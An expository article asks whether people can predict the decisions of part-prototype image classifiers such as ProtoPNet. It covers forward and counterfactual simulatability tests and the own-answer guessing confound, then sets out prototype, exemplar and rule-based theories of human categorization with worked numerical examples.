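# Can people predict case-based neural classifiers? Prototype networks and human categorization compared

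## Case-based classifiers and what it means to predict one

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers for photographs are neural networks, and a person can't tell why a photograph received its label by looking at the millions of numbers inside the network. Case-based classifiers are meant to make the reasons for a label easier to understand. A case-based classifier scores each class by how similar the input is to stored cases, or to parts of them, and returns the class with the highest score. Its decisions can then be explained in a familiar way, such as by saying that this bird resembles those birds.

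*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) traces how ProtoPNet, the first network to compare images part by part, identified a woodpecker in a photograph. The network divides a photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a feature vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. It also stores ten vectors, called learned prototypes, for each of 200 bird species. Each prototype comes from a patch of one training photograph, such as a head or a stretch of wing. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new photograph and converts the distance into a similarity score, which is higher when the distance is smaller. In the traced example, the bird's head matched a stored head of a red-bellied woodpecker with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network weighted the scores, added them up for each species and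 correctly picked the species with the largest total.

All these distances are between feature vectors, which lie in what researchers call the latent space. Training moves patches in this space toward learned prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. The training objective rewards correct labels and well-separated classes, but has no term for how similar patches look to people. Two patches can therefore be close together in latent space and look quite different to a person.

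The most important person here is the overseer, who is responsible for the classifier's decisions and can intervene when it is about to make a mistake. One example is a radiologist who reads scans with a classifier's help.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning as "qualitatively similar" to the way ornithologists and physicians would explain a hard identification. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) still uses similar language, introducing case-based reasoning as "a human-like problem-solving paradigm". These remarks can suggest any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

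One claim is that the network computes as people do. This is a claim about mechanism, and psychologists disagree about whether people categorize by comparing an item with a category average, comparing it with remembered individuals, or testing stated conditions. It is also a stronger claim than the one in *This Looks Like That*, which compares the network with how people describe their thinking, because those descriptions may not match how people actually recognize a bird.

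Another is that people can follow the network's explanation of a decision once they see it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, break this into three parts: recognizing what a learned prototype depicts, agreeing that the matched patch resembles it, and understanding how the matches lead to the final label. Finding an explanation convincing is not enough, since participants in *HIVE*, a set of human studies of visual explanations by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

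The remaining claim is that people can predict the network's decisions on new inputs. Researchers call a model simulatable when this holds.

None of the three guarantees another. Two birdwatchers may both identify birds by comparing them with birds they remember, yet disagree because they remember different birds or attend to different markings. A network could use the same method and be unpredictable to both of them for the same reasons. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks that compare image parts, treats the gap between latent similarity and human similarity as an unresolved problem. Conversely, anyone who knows a thermostat's setting can predict what it will do, although it does not work as people do. As for following an explanation, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to rate how well explanations showed the reasons for a model's output,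 and then to predict the output for an edited input. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, although with 32 participants they could not rule out a modest link.

An explanation that arrives with a decision may help an overseer catch a mistake, provided that someone reads it in time, but it doesn't show which photographs should never have gone to the classifier. To anticipate a failure, the overseer must be able to tell that the classifier will get an input wrong before anyone has seen the output. Testing in advance cannot fully replace this ability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that for complex tasks nobody can write a complete list of the scenarios in which a system may fail. The overseer has to extrapolate from known decisions to unknown ones, and only the claim about prediction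 implies that people can do that.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Two kinds of test measure this ability, and both go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a participant might see a new photograph of a woodpecker and predict which species the network will classify it as. A participant who answers with the bird's true species will be wrong if the network misclassifies it.

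In counterfactual simulation, as the term is used here, a person who knows the network's decision on one input predicts its output for a version that the experimenters have edited. For example, a person who knows that the network labeled a photograph a red-bellied woodpecker predicts what it will output if the wing is hidden. In the original proposal, people had to work out for themselves what change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because that made it easier to run at scale.

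A raw score on either test reflects both what people learned from the explanations and what they would have guessed without them, so Hase and Bansal measured prediction twice. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with only explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

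*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the same before-and-after comparison for question-answering models. The predictor sees the original input, the model's answer to it and an edited input, and guesses how the model will answer the edited input. It then guesses again after also seeing an explanation of the original answer. The explanation helps to the extent that the second guess matches the model's actual answer to the edited input more often than the first.

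One weakness of counterfactual tests is that the person knows the original output, so they can do well by guessing "no change" if most edits don't affect it. To counter this, Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that each input had an even chance of keeping its original output.

### What the predictor has to go on

Prediction scores also depend on how much the experimenter reveals about the input in question.

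People get the most help when they see the network's explanation for the same input whose classification they must predict. If the explanation is complete, they only have to find the species with the highest total. Hase and Bansal criticize earlier studies in which explanations could give away the answer in this way. Experimenters can hide the numbers, as Kim and colleagues did with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, but Davoodi and colleagues object that people then no longer follow the process by which the network decides. Both points have merit. A test with hidden scores measures whether people's own judgment of the matches leads them to the network's answer, which is reasonable to test but different from whether they can find the answer from the scores.

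*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot of this type with 33 people. In each trial, participants saw four explanations for one photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. For ProtoViT, a classifier that compares image parts with learned prototypes, their picks matched the true species in 39.4% of trials and the model's prediction in 46.5%. Random guessing would match the true species 25% of the time. The estimates are rough, with 99 trials per model, but they illustrate why a study should count the two kinds of match separately.

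A less informative arrangement shows people cases similar to the input but no scores. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball. One group saw only the photograph. The other group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbors on a two-dimensional map of the network's features in two of the three blocks of trials. The classifier was not case-based, so the neighbors gave a hint about its latent space but were not the cases behind its decision. Someone shown a case-based classifier's stored cases without the scores would have somewhat better information.

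In the arrangement that gives people the least information, they see explanations only of earlier inputs and must apply what they learned to new ones. Hase and Bansal's forward test works this way, and its participants could not look back at the earlier examples while predicting. Of these arrangements, this one is closest to the position of an overseer who wants to anticipate a failure. If people predict well when they see an explanation of the current input, that does not show they would do well here, because they may read the decision off the explanation and learn nothing that helps with the next photograph.

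### Own-answer guessing

A person who knows nothing about a classifier can often predict its output rather well by labeling the input themselves and assuming the classifier will choose the same label. This strategy, called own-answer guessing, can produce high scores without any understanding of the model.

Suppose a task has two classes, such as "woodpecker" and "not a woodpecker". The model is right on 90% of inputs and the person on 98%. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on the photographs the model gets wrong than on any others. Over 1,000 photographs, the own-answer guesser would do as follows.

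| | Photographs | Correct predictions of the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Model wrong | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 884 | 88.4% |

The total comes from a formula in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) for the agreement of two independent observers. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, they are both right or both wrong with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), here 0.882 + 0.002 = 0.884. With two classes, two wrong answers must be the same, so this is also the probability that the guess matches the model's answer.

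The guesser scores a respectable 88.4% overall but misses 98 of the model's 100 failures, which are the cases an overseer most needs to foresee. Guessers who are better at the task predict even fewer failures. If the guesser's errors are independent of the model's, the guesser predicts a share 1 − q of the model's errors, so a person who never mislabels a photograph predicts none of them and still scores 90% overall.

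People rely heavily on their own answers when predicting a classifier's. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked participants which of two labels an image classifier would choose. Without any explanation, people predicted 85.26% of the classifier's correct answers and 32.54% of its errors. Someone who knew every true label and always predicted their own answer would score 100% and 0%. Participants probably differed from this pattern partly because they did not know some categories well, such as closely related breeds of terrier. The more familiar the categories were, the worse people were at predicting errors. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) presents a formal theory in which people first project their own beliefs onto an AI system, then revise them as they receive explanations.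 The same tendency appears outside image classification. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people overestimate how closely the choices of the language model GPT-4o resemble human choices.

In the baseball study, a sensible baseline was hard to beat. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so someone who always predicted the correct label would score 14. People who saw only the photographs labeled about 98% of them correctly, but in the last block they averaged only 12.8 correct predictions. Glasgow and colleagues report 14.3 for the group with neighbors, which is clearly better than 12.8 but barely above the baseline of 14.

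Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because some photographs are hard for everyone. The usual measure of shared errors is error consistency, which is 0 when two observers agree no more than their accuracies imply and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues found values near 0 between people and the networks of the time, both for line drawings and for images with misleading textures. Later figures are higher, with *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in training sets, reporting 0.15 to 0.45. *HumanVQA* (2026), which uses questions about pictures, reports about 0.4 for the best match between a model and a group of people, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) likewise finds that people share more errors with one another than with almost any model.

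Shared errors give the guesser limited help. In the woodpecker example, an error consistency of 0.15 would raise the share of the model's failures that the person predicts from 2% to about 11%. The share can't exceed 20%, because the person makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 and the model makes 100.

One remedy is to choose test inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them. People who predict the model's output by giving their own answer then score 50%, however good they are at the task, provided their errors are independent of the model's. Hase and Bansal balanced their data by model correctness for this reason. The remedy is less effective when the predictors and the model make the same errors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of human predictors on balanced text data. The language models were given only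 the task description and class names, with no examples of the classifier's behavior, but still scored above 70% on several datasets. Since half the inputs were classifier errors, a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of those errors. The language models did this by solving the task themselves and making similar errors. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the classifier's errors. It also helps to report predictions on those errors separately and compare them with the same predictors' results before they learned anything about the model.

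## Three accounts of how people categorize

Psychologists have three rival accounts of how people categorize things. In the prototype account, people compare an item with the average of each category. In the exemplar account, they compare it with members of each category that they remember. In the rule account, they check whether it meets stated conditions. Each account has mathematical versions that predict how a person will classify a given item, so researchers can see where the predictions differ.

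In an invented example, a birdwatcher knows two kinds of bird, A and B, that differ only in the length of a stripe on the wing. The birdwatcher has seen three A birds, with stripes of 1, 2 and 9 millimeters, and three B birds, with stripes of 6, 6.5 and 7 millimeters. Two new birds then appear, with stripes of 8.5 and 4.5 millimeters. For each new bird, the prototype and exemplar models below favor opposite answers, while a simple rule gives B both times.

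### Comparing an item with category averages

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) credits Posner and Keele (1968) with proposing that people who see members of a category form an impression of its central tendency and come to judge new items by it. Psychologists call this central tendency a prototype, but the term "category average" avoids confusion with ProtoPNet's learned prototypes, which are not averages.

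The psychologist Eleanor Rosch pointed out that people also find some members of a category better examples of it than others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture and fruit. They scored each attribute by the number of things in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each thing's attributes. The totals correlated strongly with earlier ratings of how good an example each thing was. Among the 20 pieces of furniture, chairs had the highest rating and telephones the lowest.

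This explains what makes a chair a good example of furniture, but not how someone classifies an unfamiliar object. Rosch and Mervis say they are describing the structure of categories, not a mental process, and they object to defining a prototype solely as an average of attributes. The procedure of comparing items with averages comes from Stephen Reed's work on drawings of faces. Reed and Friedman (1973), in *Perceptual vs conceptual categorization*, give its decision rule, which is to measure the item's distance from each category's average and choose the closer category.

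They applied the rule to descriptions of people living in two suburbs. Participants saw five residents of each suburb, described by age, income, number of children and years of education after high school, then decided which suburb new people lived in. The average resident of suburb A was 39, earned $10,000 a year, and had 4.2 children and 2 years of further education. The average resident of suburb B was 31, earned $8,400, and had 2.6 children and 1.6 years of further education.

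With several attributes, the distance depends on how much each one counts. Psychologists represent this with attention weights, which are larger for attributes that matter more to the person classifying. For example, a new resident might be 30, earn $10,000, and have five children and two years of further education. The table gives this resident's distance from each suburb's average in steps, where a step is the spacing between neighboring values in the study: five years of age, $2,000, two children or two years of education. It uses the weights Reed and Friedman calculated to separate the two suburbs as well as possible.

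| Attribute | Distance from A's average | Distance from B's average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Income | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Children | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Education | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Total, all attributes equal | 2.2 | 2.4 | |
| Total, weighted | 0.92 | 0.58 | |

If all attributes count equally, the new resident belongs to suburb A. With the weights, age counts most and the resident belongs to suburb B. So two people can compare the same person with the same averages and disagree because they weight the attributes differently. Participants did differ in their weights. Of the 123, 48 said they based their emphasis on what distinguished the two lists of residents, while 54 relied on their own beliefs about where people live. Those 54 gave income the most weight, although age separated the suburbs better.

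### From distances to probabilities

Reed's rule always gives the same answer for the same item. People are less consistent, so later models predict the probability of each answer. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) writes the prototype and exemplar accounts in one notation, which shows that both calculate distances, convert them into similarities, and convert the similarities into probabilities.

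The distance between a new item x and a stored case or average y is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where x₁ and y₁ are the values of x and y on the first dimension, w₁ is the attention weight on that dimension, and so on for the others. A dimension with a weight of 0 has no effect. This version adds up absolute differences, as Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, do for dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. Battleday and colleagues use squared differences instead.

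Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

Identical items have a similarity of 1. The number c, called sensitivity, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. When c = 1, similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.02 at a distance of 4.

The last step is the choice rule, which gives the probability that a person puts x in category A when the alternative is B:

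P(A) = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

S(A) and S(B) are the item's similarities to the two categories. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how consistently people choose the more similar category. At γ = 0 they answer at random, at γ = 1 they choose each category in proportion to its similarity, and at very high values they almost always choose the more similar one. With more than two categories, the denominator has one term for each category.

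In the prototype model, S(A) is the item's similarity to A's average. For the two kinds of bird, A's average is (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4 and B's is (6 + 6.5 + 7)/3 = 6.5. Let the attention weight, c and γ all equal 1. The bird with a stripe of 8.5 is 4.5 from A's average and 2 from B's, so

P(A) = exp(−4.5) / (exp(−4.5) + exp(−2)) = 0.0111 / (0.0111 + 0.1353) = 0.08

The bird with a stripe of 4.5 is 0.5 from A's average and again 2 from B's, so

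P(A) = exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−2)) = 0.6065 / (0.6065 + 0.1353) = 0.82

The prototype model therefore predicts that the birdwatcher will probably call the 8.5 bird B and the 4.5 bird A. No bird of kind A has had a stripe near 4.5, but the model keeps only the averages, so this doesn't affect its prediction.

### Adding up similarity to remembered members

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered category members, not with an average. In their context model, the new item brings similar members to mind. S(A) is the item's summed similarity to every remembered member of A, and the choice rule has γ = 1. People can follow this rule without adding up the similarities. If a new bird calls up a single remembered bird, with a probability proportional to the similarity between them, and the birdwatcher repeats that bird's label, the answers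 will follow the same proportions. Medin and Schaffer consider a version in which people rely on the first member they retrieve.

The sums for the two new birds are as follows, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Remembered bird | Similarity to 8.5 | Similarity to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stripe 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0302 |
| A, stripe 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0821 |
| A, stripe 9 | 0.6065 | 0.0111 |
| **Sum for A** | **0.6086** | **0.1234** |
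| B, stripe 6 | 0.0821 | 0.2231 |
| B, stripe 6.5 | 0.1353 | 0.1353 |
| B, stripe 7 | 0.2231 | 0.0821 |
| **Sum for B** | **0.4406** | **0.4406** |
| **P(A)** | 0.6086 / 1.0491 = **0.58** | 0.1234 / 0.5639 = **0.22** |

The prototype model gives the opposite answer in both cases. At 8.5, almost all of A's score comes from the one bird with a stripe of 9, which is close enough to outweigh three moderately similar B birds. At 4.5, no remembered bird is very close, but the B birds are closer overall.

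Reed and Friedman also tested a rule that compares the item with every member of each category but picks the category whose members are closer on average. The 8.5 bird is 4.83 from A's members on average and 2 from B's, so this rule picks B, whereas the exemplar model favors A. The two A birds with short stripes raise A's average distance, but in the exemplar model they add almost nothing to A's score and subtract nothing from it. Similarity in that model falls exponentially with distance, so near members count much more than far ones, and increasingly so as sensitivity rises. With c = 2, the exemplar model's probability of A at 8.5 rises from 0.58 to 0.83.

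Sensitivity also behaves differently in the two models. In the prototype model, doubling c has the same effect as doubling γ, because each category has only one similarity and both numbers multiply its distance. In the exemplar model, c acts on each remembered member before the similarities are added, so it changes which memories count. γ acts on the total afterward and changes how firmly the person acts on those memories.

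The original context model dealt with features that have only two values, such as red or blue. Each mismatch on a feature has a similarity between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies these numbers to get the overall similarity. A single important mismatch can therefore make the overall similarity low even when many other features match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but isn't categorized as one. If being alive matters enough, the similarity for that mismatch is near 0, and so is the product.

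Multiplying similarities also makes a close match and a distant one add up to more than two middling matches. Suppose items have four features and each mismatch multiplies similarity by s. A new item that differs from one remembered member in one feature and from another in three has a summed similarity of s + s³. An item that differs from both members in two features has 2s². The first sum is larger whenever s is between 0 and 1, because the difference is s(1 − s)². With s = 0.5, the sums are 0.625 and 0.5. Counting matching features would not separate the two items, since each has four matches in total.

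Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) extended the idea to continuous dimensions such as length and brightness. It uses the distance and similarity formulas above. Similarities on the separate dimensions are still multiplied, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The attention weights now determine how much a mismatch on each dimension lowers similarity. The model can also include a bias toward one of the answers.

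An exemplar model doesn't require a perfect memory. Medin and Schaffer expect what people store to depend on what they attend to. Someone testing the idea that red cards belong in one pile and green cards in another may remember little about the shapes on the cards. That person will then ignore shape when judging a new card, while still comparing it with individual remembered cards.

### Several averages per category

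A model can also divide a category into clusters and store the average of each. It is the prototype model if each category has one cluster, and the exemplar model if every member has its own. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe SUSTAIN, a well-known clustering model that usually ends up between the two. It starts simply and adds a cluster only after a surprise, such as a wrong prediction or an item unlike any it has stored.

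In the bird example, someone who had seen only A's short stripes would expect a bird with a stripe of 9 to be B. The mistake would prompt a second cluster for A. Kind A would then have one average at 1.5 and another at 9, while B kept its single average at 6.5. Adding up similarities to the cluster averages in the same way as before gives

- at 8.5, P(A) = (0.0009 + 0.6065) / (0.0009 + 0.6065 + 0.1353) = 0.82
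- at 4.5, P(A) = (0.0498 + 0.0111) / (0.0498 + 0.0111 + 0.1353) = 0.31

Adding one average makes both answers match the exemplar model's. SUSTAIN uses only the most active cluster instead of a sum, but it gives the same answers here because the nearest cluster belongs to A at 8.5 and to B at 4.5. The probabilities still differ from the exemplar model's, mainly because B's three birds now count as one average.

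### Testing conditions and storing exceptions

On the rule account, the birdwatcher might settle on "A if the stripe is shorter than 4, otherwise B". The cutoff is halfway between the longest of A's short stripes and the shortest of B's, and equals A's average only by coincidence. The rule classifies birds with stripes of 8.5 and 4.5 as B. It sorts five of the six known birds correctly but misclassifies the A bird with a stripe of 9.

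Most everyday categories have no simple rule that works for every member. *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) therefore proposes that people form simple, imperfect rules and memorize occasional exceptions. Its model, RULEX, can sort items without storing any of them completely. In one example from Nosofsky and Palmeri, nine training items each have four features with two possible values. A rule about the first feature sorts seven of the items correctly, and a person can handle the other two by remembering only three features of each.

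For continuous dimensions, RULEX needs a way to decide when a new item is similar enough to an exception for the exception to apply. Nosofsky and Palmeri give the probability as

P(use exceptions) = E / (E + v)

where E is the item's summed similarity to the stored exceptions and v sets how reluctant the person is to use them. Otherwise, the person applies the rule. In the bird example, the only exception is the A bird with a stripe of 9. With c = 1 and v = 0.3, the 8.5 bird has a probability of 0.6065 / (0.6065 + 0.3) = 0.67 of being treated as an exception and labeled A. For the 4.5 bird the probability is only 0.04. Storing one exception thus reverses the rule's likely answer at 8.5 and barely affects it at 4.5. A more reluctant person, with v above 0.61, would still be more likely to answer B at 8.5.

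RULEX includes an exemplar process for the exceptions, so rules and remembered cases are not always competing explanations. Nosofsky and Palmeri consider RULEX incomplete on its own and aim for a model that combines it with more general exemplar memory.

The model also predicts that people will differ. Another birdwatcher could use two cutoffs, "B if the stripe is between 4 and 8, otherwise A", which sorts all six known birds correctly with no exceptions. This person would confidently label the 8.5 bird A. A group average may therefore describe no one in the group. If half the group always answers A and half always answers B, the average is 50%, the same as a similarity model would predict for an undecided individual.

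COVIS (competition between verbal and implicit systems) is a theory that people learn categories with two competing systems, an explicit one that tests rules and an implicit one that learns differently. *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning* (Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues, 1998) introduced the theory, and *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes how it works. The explicit system holds one candidate rule in working memory and applies it. When feedback shows an error, the system may select another rule and switch attention to it. This continues until the person performs well enough or concludes that no satisfactory rule exists.

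A procedural system learns gradually through practice and immediate feedback. It can learn categories that people find hard or impossible to put into words. The explicit system suppresses the procedural one as long as explicit rules work.

Ashby and Valentin illustrate the division with striped discs that vary in the width and angle of their stripes. If narrow stripes mean A and wide stripes mean B, people can find the rule and state it. If the boundary runs diagonally, so that the category depends on width and angle together, no verbal rule separates the categories and people must rely on the procedural system. Their real-world example is deciding whether an X-ray shows a tumor, a skill that takes years of training and that expert radiologists can only partly explain. If COVIS is right, experts may give reasons that describe the verbal system when they used the procedural system to decide.

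### Typical, atypical and exceptional items

The prototype and exemplar accounts both predict that people will classify a typical item easily, because it lies near its category's average and usually resembles many members. For a new B bird with a stripe of 6.5, the prototype model gives B a probability of 0.92 and the exemplar model gives it 0.96. Both accounts may also explain why people often classify a category's average well even when they have never seen it. This result seems to favor the prototype account, but Nosofsky and Johansen point out that the average may be similar to many remembered members, while any one of those members may be highly similar only to itself. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores whether an item's summed similarity to remembered members also explains people's typicality ratings.

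The prototype and exemplar models make different predictions when a category has no members near its average. For a bird with a stripe of 4, which matches A's average exactly, the prototype model gives A a probability of 0.92. The exemplar model gives 0.42, because the nearest birds on either side are equally close and B has more birds nearby.

On the rule account, everything that meets a category's strict definition is an equally good member, so being typical does not matter in itself. Nosofsky and Palmeri allow for people misjudging an item or misplacing the cutoff, and such errors are most likely for items near the cutoff. A bird with a stripe of 3.9 would then be more likely to be misclassified than one with a stripe of 1, even though 3.9 is much closer to A's average.

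Atypical items need not be hard to classify on any of the accounts. Whales, as Medin and Schaffer note, are less typical mammals than cows. A person who compares animals with averages might misclassify a whale because it looks more like the average fish. Someone who remembers other whales and knows that they were mammals would have no difficulty, and neither would someone whose rule is to ask whether the animal nurses its young.

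Exceptional items resemble another category more than their own. The A bird with a stripe of 9 is an example. The prototype model gives it a probability of only 0.08 of being labeled A, even when the same bird is shown again. The model gives the same probability for every stripe longer than 6.5, because any further length adds equally to the bird's distance from both prototypes. When the bird is shown again, the exemplar model gives a probability of 0.79 that it is labeled A, and the version of RULEX above gives 0.77. A rule with no stored exceptions labels it B.

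RULEX and the exemplar model differ more in their predictions about memory. If people store mainly exceptions, as in RULEX, they should recognize the 9 bird more reliably than birds that follow the rule. In some versions of the prototype account, people also remember individual members, but these memories fade faster than the average does. A birdwatcher who categorizes this way might correctly label the 9 bird A today and call it B a week later.

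## Which account fits human behavior

Researchers compare the accounts by teaching people invented categories and recording which items they misclassify. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) designed the best-known set of such categories. Their eight items differ in three features with two values each, such as black or white, large or small, and square or triangular. If divisions that differ only by swapping features or labels count as the same, there are six ways to divide the eight items into two categories of four.

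In Type I, one feature decides the category, so category A might contain all the black items. In Type II, two features decide it together, so category A might contain the black squares and the white triangles. Types III to V have a rule with exceptions, and in Type VI people have to memorize every item. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces human data in which difficulty rises from Type I to Type VI, with errors on 2% of Type I trials and 20% of Type VI trials.

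People find Type II easier than Type IV, but the prototype account predicts the opposite. In Type II, half the members of each category are black and half are square, so the categories have identical averages, and someone who compared items with averages could only guess. Comparing items with averages works much better for Type IV, because category A contains one item with all three of the category's typical features and three items with two of them.

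The exemplar model can reproduce the human order, but only if attention shifts to the features that matter. Suppose that when a person attends equally to all three features, a mismatch on one multiplies similarity by 0.2. If the person ignores one feature and splits attention equally between the other two, a mismatch on either multiplies similarity by 0.09. If all the attention goes to one feature, a mismatch on it multiplies similarity by 0.008. The table gives the model's average probability of a correct answer for four of the types.

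| | Features that matter | Equal attention | Attention only on features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Type II | 2 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Type IV | 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Type VI | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With equal attention to every dimension, the model wrongly predicts that Type IV is easier than Type II. The rule account predicts the human order too, because a rule covers every item in Types I and II, leaves exceptions in Type IV and doesn't help with Type VI. The results for the six types are therefore evidence against averages, but they are consistent with both exemplars and rules.

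A possible defense of averages is that people use them whenever they work, and do something else for categories like Type II. Medin and Schaffer's second experiment tests this with categories that people could learn by adding up weighted features. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*. Thirty-two people learned to sort geometric figures that varied in form, size, color and position. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

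The crucial comparison is between 1110 and 1010, which differ only in the second feature. Three of A's five members have a 1 there, as do half of B's, so a model that compares items with category averages predicts that 1110 is at least as easy as 1010, however the features are weighted. The exemplar model gives more weight to close neighbors. The item 1010 differs in one feature from two members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs in one feature from one member of A and two of B. If each mismatch again multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model gives a 0.92 probability of a correct answer for 1010 and 0.76 for 1110. People were more accurate on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts.

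At least 30 studies have used this category structure, and it provided much of the evidence for exemplar models. It has only nine members to learn, and people see them over and over.

### Exceptions early and late in learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that such experiments favor exemplar models because small categories that overlap heavily encourage people to memorize each item with its label, and because researchers usually fit their models only to answers given at the end of training. Smith and Minda therefore tracked people's answers from the start of training and used larger categories that were easier to tell apart.

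In their second experiment, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups and received feedback on each of 560 trials. Half the students learned categories that each contained an exception. One such category had a central word (for example, *gafuzi*), five words that differed from it in one letter, and an exception that shared five letters with the other category's central word (*wysero*). The word *wysezo*, for example, would belong with *gafuzi* even though it looks more like *wysero*.

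For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though the computer told them each time that they were wrong. They later learned the exceptions, and by the end they were right on 86% of trials overall.

Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in successive segments of 56 trials. They measured misfit by adding up the squared differences between predicted and observed probabilities for the 14 words, so lower is better. The prototype model fit better over the first three segments, averaging 0.47 against the exemplar model's 0.56, but the exemplar model fit better over the last three, averaging 0.30 against 0.65.

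The prototype model compares each word with category averages, which always favors the wrong category for an exception, so it could not explain how students mastered the exceptions. The exemplar model could not explain how students did so well on the central words while doing so badly on the exceptions. With settings that matched students' accuracy on the exceptions, its predicted accuracy on the central words was 19 percentage points too low. With settings that matched their accuracy on the central words, its predicted accuracy on the exceptions was 44 points too high.

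This pattern depended on the categories. For students whose categories had no exceptions, the prototype model fit significantly better early on in the first experiment but not in the second. In a third experiment, the two categories had only four members each and overlapped heavily, and the prototype model never fit better than the exemplar model. In the version where comparing items with the category averages could not sort them all correctly, the prototype model's misfit at the end was 0.73, against 0.13 for the exemplar model.

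Smith and Minda also checked whether students in the first experiment used simple rules. Rules about one or two letters fit far worse than the prototype model. But none of these rules included memorized exceptions, so the check does not exclude a model like RULEX.

Exemplar theorists replied that the comparison was unfair to their model. In Smith and Minda's version, people choose each category in proportion to the item's similarity to it (γ = 1 in the choice rule). Nosofsky and Zaki argued in 2002 that people may instead choose the more similar category nearly every time, and that an exemplar model with a higher γ can account for the early results.

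The table shows how this works for the categories with exceptions. The first two rows assume that each mismatched letter multiplies similarity by 0.5. The last row assumes higher sensitivity, so each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1. All rows assume equal attention to the six letters.

| Exemplar model | Correct on central word | Correct on exception |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity, γ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
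| Low sensitivity, γ = 3 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| High sensitivity, γ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With γ = 3, someone who has only vague memories of individual words will get the central word right and the exception wrong, as would someone who compared words with averages. As the memories become more distinct, the exception resembles the person's memory of it more than it resembles nearby words, and the person gets it right. On this view, students used the same procedure throughout, but their memories became more distinct. Smith and Minda's own fits are compatible with this, since the exemplar model's sensitivity rose steadily during training.

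γ weakens the reply because it gives the exemplar model extra freedom to match whatever people do. The reply therefore shows only that early learners could have been using remembered words. New items are a better test because a model cannot be fitted to them in advance, but Smith and Minda had analyzed only answers to the words that students practiced. Nosofsky and Zaki reported that the exemplar model did better once experiments included new items.

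A different reply concerns what people do before they rely on exemplars. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) tracked how each person classified new items as training went on. People differed, but early in learning they tended to go by a single feature, as someone testing a rule would, and later their answers looked more like those of the exemplar model. Researchers who agree that people eventually use exemplars still disagree about what people do first.

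### Fitting the models to each person

Smith and Minda analyzed students one at a time partly because their earlier work had found that pooling answers across people puts the prototype model at a disadvantage and hides how well it fits many individuals. Several recent studies also fit both models to each person and count how many people each model describes better.

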